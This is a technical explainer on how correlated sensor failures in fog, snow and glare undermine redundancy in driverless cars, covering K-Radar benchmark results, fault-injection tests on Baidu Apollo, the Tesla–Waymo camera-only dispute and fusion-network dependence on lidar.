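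The weights also have to reflect how many objects the vehicle encounters in each weather condition, not just how many hours it drives in that condition. If fog is most common during the morning school run, the vehicle encounters pedestrians in fog more often than fog's share of driving time would suggest.

Operating limits also change the weights. If the vehicle stays parked for nine-tenths of the fog, the joint miss rate of its two cameras falls from 0.25% to about 0.025%. Adding the lidar instead lowers it only to 0.075%. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a framework for designing driverless vehicles, recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. Here the fog limit covers the critical condition better than the lidar does. But the limit works only if the vehicle recognises fog in time, and a vehicle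 that sets out in clear air can still run into a fog bank.

### How far researchers have measured the dependence

Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the carmaker Audi, also calculated how dependence between errors affects a system of very reliable sensors. They considered three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, each making a dangerous error once in 10 million hours. If the sensors err independently, the vote fails about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. With a correlation of only 0.00001 between their errors, it fails about 3 × 10⁻¹² times per hour, roughly 7 million times as often.

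Such a small correlation has this effect because the errors are so rare. For rare errors, the correlation is approximately the probability that one sensor errs when another has just done so. If the sensors were independent, that probability would be about 10⁻¹² for each measurement, which lasts a twentieth of a second. A correlation of one in 100,000 makes it about ten million times higher. The three sensors together are still about 30,000 times as reliable as one, so the redundancy remains valuable, but the calculation needs a numerical value for the correlation because "nearly independent" is too vague.

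In the worked example, the correlations are much larger for the two cameras (0.41) and for the camera and lidar (0.30), but only 0.0013 for the camera and radar. Berk and colleagues used the same correlation for every pair of sensors, which would hide this difference. They let a single sensor's error rate vary with the weather, using invented shares of 65% sunshine, 15% cloud, 15% rain and 5% snow, and noted that the shares differ by region. But they did not connect those changing rates to the correlation between sensors. The covariance formula makes that connection. If two sensors both get worse in snow, their errors must be correlated unless something else cancels the effect.

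They did not measure the correlation, although it determines how much test driving their method requires. They expected proving the correlation was low to take more testing than measuring the sensors one at a time.

In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German conference paper on proving that perception is safe, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) argued that radar, cameras and lidar should be only weakly dependent because they use different physical principles. They gave no data for this claim, which is plausible for radar and cameras in fog, but not for cameras and lidar, which lose their signal to the same droplets. They did recognise that a sensor may have to be left out of the calculation at night or when it is dirty. For these cases they suggested restricting operation, adding lighting or cleaning, or recalculating, for example with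 three working sensors for 80% of the time and two for the rest.

The 2018 paper also describes a way to estimate each sensor's error rate from ordinary driving, without labels for what was on the road. A statistical model compares the sensors' detections and infers which sensor was probably wrong when they disagree. When all the sensors miss the same object, they don't disagree, so the model can estimate how often this happens only by assuming how the sensors' errors depend on each other. Berk and colleagues state that the results are correct only if that assumption is adequate.

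*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors with overlapping views and compared its estimates with a reference built from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimated reliabilities of the individual sensors had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. This is encouraging for single sensors, but it does not show how often several sensors miss the same object in fog.

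Measurements of how often cameras, lidar and radar miss the same object in each type of weather are hard to find. Possenti and colleagues reported in November 2026 that earlier work had considered combined faults "only marginally". They point to one test framework, FADE, that injects faults caused by the same environmental condition in two or more sensors. FADE covers cameras and lidar but not radar. Injecting such faults can show how a vehicle copes when both sensors are impaired, but not how often both miss the same pedestrian on a real road.

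The missing measurement is a count, in each kind of weather, of the objects that channel A misses, those that channel B misses and those that both miss, made against a reference that the weather does not impair. If each camera misses 50% of objects in fog and both miss the same object 40% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they failed independently, the difference is the dependence that the weather classes failed to capture. Without such counts, a safety case can still include the worst case alongside the calculated rate. For the two cameras in the example, the worst case is 0.60%, the same as for one camera alone.

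## What lidar and radar add, and where all three still fail

In the worked example, replacing the second camera with a radar cut the share of objects that both sensors missed from 0.25% to 0.007%, while replacing it with a lidar cut it only to 0.15%. These figures rest on invented miss rates, but recordings from real fog, rain and snow broadly support ranking radar above lidar as the second sensor. However, radar alone is poor at finding pedestrians, and when snow covers a camera, snow often weakens the lidar too.

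### What lidar covers

Lidar is the best sensor to pair with a camera in the dark, because it emits its own light and measures shape instead of colour. If a lidar's beams are 0.1° apart, neighbouring beams land about 4 centimetres apart at 23 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. A cat 25 centimetres long and 15 high reflects about two dozen of them at that distance, day or night, even if it is the same colour as the road. At 100 metres the beams are 17 centimetres apart, and the cat may reflect only one.

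Lidar also helps when mud covers a camera's lens or low sun dazzles it, except in directions close to the sun. It cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. In thick fog, the droplets that obscure the camera's view also weaken the lidar's signal, which reduced its range to 26 metres in the earlier calculation. Waymo (2026) says changes to its latest lidar help it penetrate weather and heavy road spray on motorways. This claim would be easier to judge with a range in metres at a stated visibility.

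### What radar covers

Radar covers fog, darkness and glare, and most snowfall as long as its own cover stays free of water and slush. The long wavelength that carries it through fog also limits its detail. An antenna of width *D* can separate two objects only if the angle between them is at least about

*θ* = *λ*/*D*

in radians, where *λ* is the wavelength. For a 77-gigahertz radar with an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is about 2.2°, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian within 2 metres of a parked car can therefore merge with it, unless the two differ enough in distance or speed. Matching the lidar's 0.1° would take an antenna about 2.2 metres wide, which is wider than most cars.

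Movement helps radar recognise people. A walking person's arms and legs swing at different speeds from the body, producing a recognisable pattern of Doppler shifts that is absent when the person stands still.

*DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) adds a camera to a modified version of RADE-Net, the group's earlier radar-only network. RADE-Net reached an average precision of 57% for ordinary cars but only 5% for pedestrians, while DinoRADE reached 71% for cars and 33% for pedestrians. Although average precision is not a miss rate, 5% is far too low if radar is supposed to find pedestrians when the camera cannot.

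Part of that weakness comes from the training data. Pedestrians made up only 1.6% of the labelled objects in normal weather and 0% in rain, but 24% in fog and 28% in sleet. DinoRADE accordingly scored 51% on pedestrians in fog and 1% in normal weather. A radar network trained on more pedestrians might do much better. Until someone shows that, the evidence for pairing cameras with radar remains weaker for pedestrians than for cars.

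### Scores in real fog, rain and snow

*Seeing Through Fog*, which Bijelic and colleagues published in 2020, set the direction for research on combining sensors in bad weather. It provided recordings from several sensors in varied weather, along with a network that accounted for how uncertain each sensor's data were. Because weather harms sensors unequally, the network was meant to rely on whichever was least affected, and most later work has the same aim.

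Many of the newer tests use K-Radar, a public dataset of 58 drives in seven weather conditions, with about 35,000 frames from a camera, a lidar and a radar that also measures height. The table below shows scores for detecting ordinary cars up to 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side. For each combination of sensors, it lists the detector with the highest overall score among those Leitgeb and colleagues compared.

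| Condition | Lidar | Lidar and camera | Radar | Radar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.3% | 84.5% | 66.3% | 72.8% |
| Overcast | 68.8% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 45.7% | 53.3% | 82.1% | 69.7% |
| Rain | 53.6% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| Sleet | 44.8% | 49.6% | 69.4% | 58.4% |
| Light snow | 63.4% | 68.7% | 63.9% | 70.4% |
| Heavy snow | 36.7% | 44.9% | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| All conditions | 51.0% | 55.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

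Comparing sensors within a row, with radar as a rough control, is safer than comparing scores down a column, because the scenes differ between rows. Radar, for example, scored higher in fog than in normal weather, which Leitgeb and colleagues attribute to the positions and distances of the labelled cars. Lidar scored 12% higher than radar in normal weather, 44% lower in fog and 47% lower in heavy snow.

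Lidar and camera together scored highest of all in normal weather but lost almost half their score in heavy snow, as expected of two sensors that share a weakness. The camera still helped in every condition, so the pair did not fail completely.

DinoRADE, which combines radar with a camera, scored higher than the radar-only RADE-Net in four conditions and lower in fog, sleet and heavy snow. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the camera may not explain all of the difference. When Leitgeb and colleagues changed only the camera input, using updated labels, the overall score rose from 62% to 70%, but they did not break that result down by weather.

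#### Adding lidar to camera and radar

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, also used K-Radar but scored each car's position and outline as seen from above, which is an easier test. Their results are not directly comparable with those in the first table, because scores depend heavily on the scoring rules and the training data. For example, the radar detector RTNH scores 50% in normal weather in Leitgeb and colleagues' comparison and 22% in another K-Radar study. Differences within one study are therefore more informative than differences between studies.

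The first two columns show scores for the detector CRN before and after Park, Jeong and Yoon added lidar. The last two show scores for L4DR, a detector designed for lidar and radar, before and after they added a camera and their own method for ignoring bad parts of the image.

| Condition | Camera and radar | The same with lidar | Lidar and radar | The same with camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9% | 71.1% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
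| Overcast | 54.6% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Fog | 66.3% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Rain | 40.0% | 67.1% | 78.2% | 82.6% |
| Sleet | 32.4% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Light snow | 57.4% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Heavy snow | 40.4% | 49.1% | 53.8% | 60.4% |

Lidar added 31 points in normal weather, 27 in rain and 21 in fog, but only 12 in sleet and 9 in heavy snow, so it helped least where the camera was weakest. The gain in fog is larger than the earlier range calculations suggest, probably because visibility in much of K-Radar's fog was above 50 metres or because many of the cars were close. These scores are therefore not good evidence that lidar works well in thick fog.

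CRN was built for radars that don't measure height, so Park, Jeong and Yoon removed the height data before running it. This probably weakened the camera–radar version, and adding lidar might have improved the results less if the radar network had been better.

Even the best combination, which used all three sensors, scored 22 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather. Radar loses little signal in snow, so in principle it should have limited the drop. It may not have done so partly because fused networks can depend heavily on lidar, which is a problem with the fusion stage.

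### When snow and sleet cover the camera

The cameras used to record the K-Radar dataset often had water, slush or snow on them. Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that weather partly blocked the view in 7,500 frames, heavily blocked it in 4,800 and completely blocked it in 4,900. Together these make up about half of the dataset, but K-Radar's team sought out bad weather, and such frames would be far less common in ordinary driving.

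Park, Jeong and Yoon sorted the 58 drives by how clear the camera image was. The image was clear in 21 drives, weather hid part of it in 28, and weather hid all of it in nine. They then tested L4DR and a second lidar–radar detector, 3D-LRF, with and without a camera. In the table, "plain camera" means that they trained the whole network together with no special treatment of bad images.

| Detector and sensors | Camera clear | Partly covered | Fully covered |
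|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR, plain camera added | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| L4DR, camera with reliability map | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF, plain camera added | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| 3D-LRF, camera with reliability map | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

With 3D-LRF, adding a covered camera to lidar and radar lowered the score by a third. The network could not detect that the image was worthless, and mixed meaningless features from it with useful ones from the other sensors.

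The reliability map is meant to prevent this. A small network gives each part of the image a value *R* between 0 (useless) and 1 (trustworthy), and the detector multiplies the camera's features there by 0.2 + 0.8*R*. Nobody had labels for which pixels were bad, so Park, Jeong and Yoon marked whole images as clear, mixed or covered. They trained the system to compare camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place, and used the degree of match as a substitute for pixel labels. When L4DR learned the map from its detection errors alone, its overall score dropped from 78.6% to 76.4%, so a network may not learn to use a weighting step well without this extra training signal.

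With the map, a covered camera did almost no harm. But the rows without a camera show that L4DR and 3D-LRF, which use only lidar and radar, scored 18 and 30 points lower in the drives where snow, rain or fog fully covered the car's camera. Some of the drop may come from different roads and traffic. The rest is expected, because lidar and radar are often at their weakest in weather that blocks the camera. A reliability map can make a network ignore the camera, but the network then depends on what lidar and radar can still detect.

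The better detectors are also slow. On the hardware in these studies, DinoRADE took 0.19 seconds per frame and L4DR with the reliability map took about 0.24. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres in the first time and 3.3 metres in the second. Leitgeb and colleagues had not optimised DinoRADE for speed, so a production version could be much faster.

### Weather missing from the training data

Most K-Radar studies train and test on the same kinds of weather, which inflates their scores. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained lidar–radar detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on other kinds of weather. One detector, L4DR, scored 32% in heavy snow in bird's-eye view, compared with 54% in Park, Jeong and Yoon's tests, where training included heavy snow. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the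 gap between their scores was only about 9 points in normal weather, compared with 22 in heavy snow.

Training on milder examples of the same weather did not help L4DR much. After training on normal weather and real light snow, it scored 31% in real heavy snow. After training on the lightest of three levels of artificial fog, it scored 66% at that level, 44% at the middle level and 35% at the heaviest.

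Li, Geng and colleagues propose a correction step that uses the radar to shift the lidar's internal signals towards their clear-weather form. This raised the score in real heavy snow from 31% to 38% and added about 0.04 seconds per frame. It helped least in the most extreme conditions, where little of the lidar's data was left to correct. An engineer who wants to claim that a lidar–radar pair works in heavy snow therefore needs recordings of heavy snow, and even then, scores so far are poor.

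### Thermal and gated cameras

A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. It needs no lamp, so darkness and headlamp glare hardly affect it, and the radiation crosses the fog only once. When the fog droplets are mostly smaller than the wavelength, a thermal camera can detect objects much further away than an ordinary camera can, but when they are mostly larger, it loses its signal at a similar rate. It also has trouble detecting a person whose clothing is the same temperature as the background. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera cannot sit behind the windscreen with the others. This removes the windscreen as a common cause of failure but adds another surface to keep clean.

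A gated camera avoids the glare from nearby droplets, but its flash, like a lidar pulse, has to travel through the fog and back, so both sensors will fail if the fog is thick enough.

In Ritter's example, only these two types showed pedestrians about 30 metres away, which is encouraging, but the example is a single scene. K-Radar has neither type, so it can't be used to compare them with lidar and radar. Of the two, a thermal camera looks like the more independent addition to the example vehicle, particularly because it responds to people, whom radar often misses.

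### Camera and lidar faults in Baidu Apollo

The K-Radar scores measure only detection, and whether a missed car leads to a crash depends on the rest of the driving software. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues used their test framework, FADE, to examine how sensor faults affect the vehicle's behaviour. They injected 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault into Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that combines data from the two sensors. The faults included hardware damage, such as a cracked lens, and interference from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or a dazzling light.

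For each fault, Tian and colleagues generated 100 scenarios in a driving simulator, with vehicles and pedestrians on motorways, city streets and junctions. Apollo first drove each scenario without the fault. If it drove safely, it repeated the scenario with the fault, so the fault caused any violation. A search program then varied the fault's settings, such as the shape and angle of raindrops, and kept the most harmful versions for the next round. A scenario counted only if more than five versions led to a violation. They repeated the experiment ten times.

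A violation meant hitting something, blocking or interrupting another road user, speeding or running a red light, or failing to reach a destination that the fault-free vehicle reached. In one case, a reddish tint made Apollo classify a green light as red, and the car stopped and held up traffic, which counts the same as a collision. The table gives the average number of violations for some of the faults that weather or lighting can cause.

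| Fault | Sensor | Violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | Camera | 0.2 |
| Dust on the lens | Camera | 1.8 |
| Ice on the lens | Camera | 2.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | Camera | 10.2 |
| Snow on the lens | Camera | 22.6 |
| Mud spots on the lens | Camera | 24.9 |
| Overexposure from strong light | Camera | 28.1 |
| Strong light | Lidar | 65.7 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the cover | Lidar | 85.8 |

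The search program looked for the worst version of each fault, so 28.1 means that a harmful kind of overexposure existed for about 28 scenarios in 100. These numbers don't measure how often a car would meet such faults on a real road, or the chance of a violation there.

"Mist" here means condensation on the lens, so the low figure is not evidence that fog is harmless. Tian and colleagues also applied an artificial fog effect from an earlier benchmark to both sensors, and it caused only 0.3 violations. Without a visibility distance, we cannot tell whether that fog was thick enough to hinder anyone. Darkening the image caused 0.4 violations, which is consistent with lidar's strength in the dark.

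#### Two sensors, one cause

Tian and colleagues tested co-faults, which are faults in two or more sensors caused by the same environmental condition. They combined camera and lidar faults from bumpy roads, sleet and strong light. They treated these as a supplement to the single faults because they considered simultaneous faults rare in real traffic. The covered cameras in K-Radar suggest that this is a poor assumption for winter weather.

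Knocking both the camera and the lidar out of position on a bumpy road caused 95.9 violations, compared with 95.0 from tilting the lidar alone. Misaligning the camera as well made little difference because Apollo depended so much on the lidar.

Strong light was the important case because it overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar, so both lost the same part of the scene and neither could compensate for the other. Tian and colleagues report that this significantly increased the number of violations, but they show the combined result only in a bar chart, without a number. If the camera and lidar faults had caused violations independently at their single-sensor rates, about 75 scenarios in 100 would have had at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.281)(1 − 0.657) is about 0.75. Only a count clearly above 75 would show that losing both sensors together was worse than expected from the separate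 losses.

They also tried some of the faults on a real vehicle with a 32-beam lidar, a camera and an educational version of Apollo. For strong light, they shone a powerful torch at the sensors from above the front of the car, and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Five times, they picked ten scenarios that had ended in a violation in the simulator, one from each repetition. Under strong light, 46 of the 50 violations (92%) happened again, compared with about 80% for a misaligned lidar and about 60% for a partly covered camera lens.

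Tian and colleagues call this the "AV failure rate", a misleading name for the share of known failures that recurred outside the simulator. The 92% figure means that most of the simulated strong-light failures were real, not that Apollo fails 92% of the time in bright light.

Apollo had no radar in these tests. Strong light hardly affects radar, so adding one might have prevented many of the violations if the fusion stage had given its data enough weight. FADE is good evidence that camera and lidar can fail together with serious consequences, but it doesn't show how a vehicle with all three sensors would perform.

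### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has never relied on lidar. Its Cybercab, a driverless taxi, has eight cameras and no radar or lidar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Waymo's vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar. Both companies run driverless taxis, and each says its choice of sensors is safer.

#### Tesla's case

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe. If their readings conflict with those from the cameras, the software has to choose which to use, and it can choose wrongly. The other argument against lidar and radar is that a car should manage with cameras because people drive with their eyes. At a conference in January 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, presented self-driving as a problem of AI rather than sensors, Crypto News Navigator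 reports.

The argument that extra sensors create conflicts has more merit than its critics usually allow. False radar echoes do cause needless braking, and in the K-Radar tests an extra sensor cut one detector's score by a third. However, that sensor was a camera, the type Tesla relies on, and a reliability map removed nearly all of the harm, so there are remedies short of removing the sensor. Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it can reveal an error, whereas two cameras in fog may both miss the same obstacle.

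People drive by sight, which shows that light carries enough information to drive about as well as a person, at least in conditions where people drive well. This argument is much weaker for fog, where people cannot see either. Both people and camera-only cars can slow down, but the car must first detect that visibility is poor. A US investigation of Tesla concerns this ability.

Tesla's best evidence is its driving record. Elluswamy told investors in 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with no notable incidents. Tesla decides what counts as notable, and the mileage is small. If incidents happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in 380,000 miles is exp(−380,000*r*), which falls below 5% only when *r* exceeds about one in 127,000 miles. So the record is good evidence against a rate higher than that, but it doesn't rule out a notable incident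 every 150,000 miles.

#### The case for several sensor types

Waymo (2026) wrote in August, "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough," citing more than 200 million miles of driverless operation. Earlier that month, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued that with "weak sensing", safety reaches a limit well before it becomes superhuman (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", including in extreme weather.

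Waymo has the far longer record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That is strong evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how Waymo would perform without lidar. Waymo's software also differs from Tesla's. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the August post also criticises systems that turn camera images directly into steering commands. The crash records of Waymo and Tesla therefore can't show how much of the difference between them is due to sensors.

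A more direct test would be to remove one sensor type at a time from the same vehicle and count the pedestrians it misses in each kind of weather. Published results would settle much of this dispute.

#### Kittens on tarmac

In October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its camera-based robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. The service had run until midnight when it launched in June 2025. Musk said the main obstacle to running later was pets that are hard to see: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, took this as an argument for both lidar and radar.

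Lidar seems able to detect small animals in complete darkness. Even a kitten half the size of the cat in the earlier example would return about half a dozen points at the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Radar may not help, because a kitten's echo is very weak and comes from right next to the road surface.

Restricting when a vehicle operates is also a good safety measure. A camera-only vehicle that is parked at 11 p.m. every night cannot hit an animal after that, and limiting operation in fog did more for the example vehicle than adding a lidar. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many hours a vehicle should be able to work and how much to spend on hardware to make that possible. Restrictions don't help a car that is already on the road when fog arrives. For that case, the K-Radar results favour having a radar and give little support to the view that lidar is enough.

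## When the fusion stage is the single point of failure

In thick fog, the example vehicle's radar may detect a pedestrian whom the cameras and lidar miss. The vehicle brakes only if the fusion stage keeps that detection. All four channels pass through this stage, so it may be a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the system fail, however much redundancy the rest of the system has. Its weaknesses are easy to overlook because many fusion networks score very well when every sensor works.

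### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Software can combine sensor data before, during or after detecting objects. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), a test of how sensor faults affect detectors, calls these early, deep and late fusion. Deep fusion is also known as feature-level fusion.

**Early fusion** attaches image information to the lidar's points. The software takes a point's position *X*, converts it from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's with a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, and projects it onto the image with a matrix *K* that describes the lens:

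*s*(*u*, *v*, 1) = *K*(*RX* + *t*)

Here *u* and *v* are the pixel's coordinates and *s* is the point's distance along the camera's line of sight. The software attaches the image data at that pixel to the point. A single network then searches the enriched points for objects. If a pedestrian has returned no lidar points, the pedestrian's pixels have no points to attach to, so the network never receives them.

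In **feature-level fusion**, each sensor has its own first layers, which turn its data into features, the internal numbers that describe edges and shapes. The network places each sensor's features on a map seen from above, using the same coordinates for both sensors. Shared layers then merge the two maps and output one list of boxes.

In **late fusion**, each sensor has its own complete network, which produces a list of bounding boxes. A separate program matches boxes that seem to belong to the same object and decides which ones to keep.

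All three methods depend on calibration, the measured values of *R* and *t*. An error of 1° in *R* shifts an object 50 metres away by about 87 centimetres, more than the width of a pedestrian. The methods also depend on synchronised clocks. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so an image and a lidar scan taken that far apart will show stationary objects ahead at different distances unless the software corrects for the vehicle's motion.

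A tracker links the boxes detected in successive frames into one object with a speed and a likely path. A decision rule then determines which objects are certain enough to brake for.

| Part | Early fusion | Feature-level fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and clocks | Shared; errors corrupt the network's input | Shared; errors misalign the features | Shared; errors prevent boxes from matching |
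| Detection network | Shared | First layers separate, the rest shared | Separate |
| Tracker | Shared | Shared | Usually shared |
| Decision rule | Shared | Shared | Shared, and includes the matching of boxes |

Sensors share the fewest components in late fusion, but those components can still discard an object that every sensor detected. Suppose a loose bracket makes the camera place a pedestrian two metres from where the radar does. The matching program may treat the two detections as different objects, each detected by only one sensor. If the decision rule requires two sensors to agree, it rejects both.

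### What happens when the lidar data disappear

The 2022 benchmark tested three detectors that fuse cameras and lidar, using recordings from nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset. When the testers deleted all the lidar points, every fused detector scored zero on both datasets, although the camera images still showed the objects. A lidar-only detector also scored zero, so the cameras had made no difference.

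A milder test imitated a problem that the testers had seen on a real vehicle. On a rainy day, a black car returned almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it returned the usual number. In the test, each object had a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points, and the images were unchanged. On nuScenes, the lidar-only detector's mAP fell by half, from 56.8% to 28.4%. The fused detectors lost between 44% and 55% of their mAP, so their cameras recovered few of the objects that the lidar had lost.

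TransFusion, the best of the three, lost little accuracy when cameras failed. With only the front camera left, its mAP fell from 66.9% to 64.4%. It lost 0.4 points under random calibration errors of up to 5°, compared with 10 points for a detector called MVX-Net. These small losses are more likely due to TransFusion making little use of its cameras than to robustness. Its mAP halved when half of its lidar frames froze.

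In 2024, Xie and colleagues also got scores of zero when they removed all lidar data from fused models. To get measurable scores, they kept the points within 45° of straight ahead, a quarter of the full circle. BEVFusion's mAP then fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, and TransFusion's from 64.5% to 3.4%, losses of about 89% and 95%. Blanking all the camera images instead reduced mAP by only 9% and 11%.

A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 35.6%. The fused version scored less than a quarter of that, even though it had the same cameras and some lidar data. A vehicle that has lost most of its lidar would therefore do better using cameras alone than using the fused model.

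Deleting points does not simulate fog, because fog leaves nearby objects detectable and adds false points. These experiments therefore don't measure how many pedestrians a vehicle would miss at a given visibility. They do show that the networks depended on lidar, which fog, snow and spray all weaken. The reaction of Baidu's Apollo to lidar faults suggested that it has a similar dependence.

### Why networks come to depend on lidar

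Part of the cause is the order in which some networks process their inputs. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that many fused detectors use lidar points, or rough boxes drawn from them, to choose which parts of the image to examine. Without points, such a detector examines none of the image, however good its camera layers are. Liang and colleagues instead built two streams that each produce a map independently, and merged the maps afterwards.

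Separate streams make it possible for a network to work without lidar, but it may still not learn to do so during training. Lidar measures distances that a camera network has to infer, so adjusting the weights on lidar features is probably the quickest way to reduce the training error. Once those features place the boxes well, little error remains to improve the camera layers. Nearly every training example also contains good lidar data, so relying on it rarely increases the error. Xie and colleagues likewise suspect that lidar features dominate during training.

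The best evidence for this explanation comes from *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trained one network in two ways. After ordinary training with both sensors, the network's mAP without lidar was 2.9%. After training on a random mixture of cameras alone, lidar alone and both sensors, each a third of the time, its mAP without lidar rose to 39.0%, and its mAP with both sensors rose slightly, from 67.4% to 68.0%. The design was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training. However, the network's score for mapping the road surface with both sensors fell from 70.4% to 68.5%.

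Training a fusion model on a mixture of faults is not enough to make it robust to all of them. In the 2022 benchmark, the testers gave MVX-Net extra training on a mixture of camera, lidar and timing faults. Its average mAP rose from 44.3% to 49.1% under camera faults but fell from 26.4% to 24.6% under lidar faults.

### Networks designed to lose a sensor

Several newer networks are designed to keep working when a sensor fails. The table lists their mAP on nuScenes. The BEVFusion in the first row is a different network from Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion.

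| Network | Camera and lidar | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, as tested by Ge and colleagues | 68.5% | 61.8% | 0.5% |
| MetaBEV (2023) | 68.0% | 63.6% | 39.0% |
| UniBEV, as reported by Essl and colleagues | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| ReliFusion (2025) | 70.6% | Not reported | 24.6% |
| SB-BEVFusion (2026) | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% |

MetaBEV, ReliFusion and SB-BEVFusion all improve greatly on BEVFusion's 0.5%, but without lidar they still lose 43%, 65% and 70% of their scores, respectively. Some of this loss is unavoidable with cameras alone. The newest network is not the best without lidar.

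ReliFusion is designed to estimate how reliable each sensor is. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, trained it on matching pairs of camera and lidar data and on pairs whose data they had corrupted. It learned from these to assign each sensor a confidence between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the sensor's contribution by that number.

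Sadeghian and colleagues also added the network's components one at a time. Without lidar, the basic network scored 5.1%. Combining camera views and earlier frames raised the score to 17.2%, a new way of merging the sensors raised it to 20.4%, and the confidence values raised it to 24.6%. Most of the gain came from making better use of the images. They tested faults in one sensor at a time, so it is unclear what confidence values the network would produce in fog, which degrades both sensors.

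*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It averages the camera and lidar features when both sensors are available, and if one is missing, it passes the other's features on unchanged. This works for an unplugged lidar because the software can detect that no data are arriving. But a lidar in fog still delivers points, so it counts as available and the network averages its poor data with the camera's.

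In tests by Essl and colleagues, SB-BEVFusion's combined nuScenes score fell from 0.70 with clean data to 0.36 in the heaviest simulated fog, barely above BEVFusion's 0.35. A more elaborate way of merging the features scored only 0.37. They call this test "camera fog" but do not say whether they also altered the lidar data. If they did not, SB-BEVFusion would have scored almost twice as high with its cameras switched off, since it scored 0.70 on lidar alone.

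None of these networks used radar, the sensor that best withstands fog. A designer could apply the same mixed training to cameras, lidar and radar, including examples in which only the radar works. This still needs to be tested, and it might not produce a network that can detect a pedestrian by radar alone, given the low radar scores for pedestrians in the previous section.

### Accepting one detection or requiring two

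Even with a separate network for each sensor, the fusion stage needs a rule for disagreements. In the worked example, fog makes each camera miss 50% of objects and the radar 1.2%. Assume for now that their misses are independent within the fog. If the vehicle accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses an object only when both do:

0.50 × 0.012 = 0.006, or 0.6%

If it requires both to agree, it responds only when both detect the object, so it misses

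1 − (0.50 × 0.988) = 0.506, or 50.6%

Under the second rule, which requires both sensors to detect an object, a vehicle with a camera and a radar misses slightly more than a vehicle with a camera alone. However much the two sensors' misses overlap, a vehicle misses at most 1.2% if it accepts either detection and at least 50% if it requires both.

Across all the driving in the example, not just in fog, the camera alone misses 0.6% of objects. Adding the radar cuts this to 0.007% if either detection is enough, but raises it to 1.6% if both are required, because the radar's misses in clear air then count too.

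Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose that the vehicle brakes only when at least two of its camera, lidar and radar detect an object. In the example's fog, the lidar misses 30% of objects and the vote misses about 15.6%, thirteen times as many as the radar alone. When the camera and lidar both miss an object in the fog, they outvote the radar that detects it, just as two iced probes could outvote a healthy one on the Airbus A330.

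#### False alarms

Designers require the camera and radar to agree because this prevents needless braking. As an invented example, suppose the camera detects an obstacle that isn't there in one of every 10,000 checks, the radar does so in one of every 1,000, and the vehicle makes ten checks a second. If either detection triggers braking, the vehicle brakes needlessly about 40 times an hour. If both sensors must agree and their errors are independent, it brakes needlessly about once every 278 hours.

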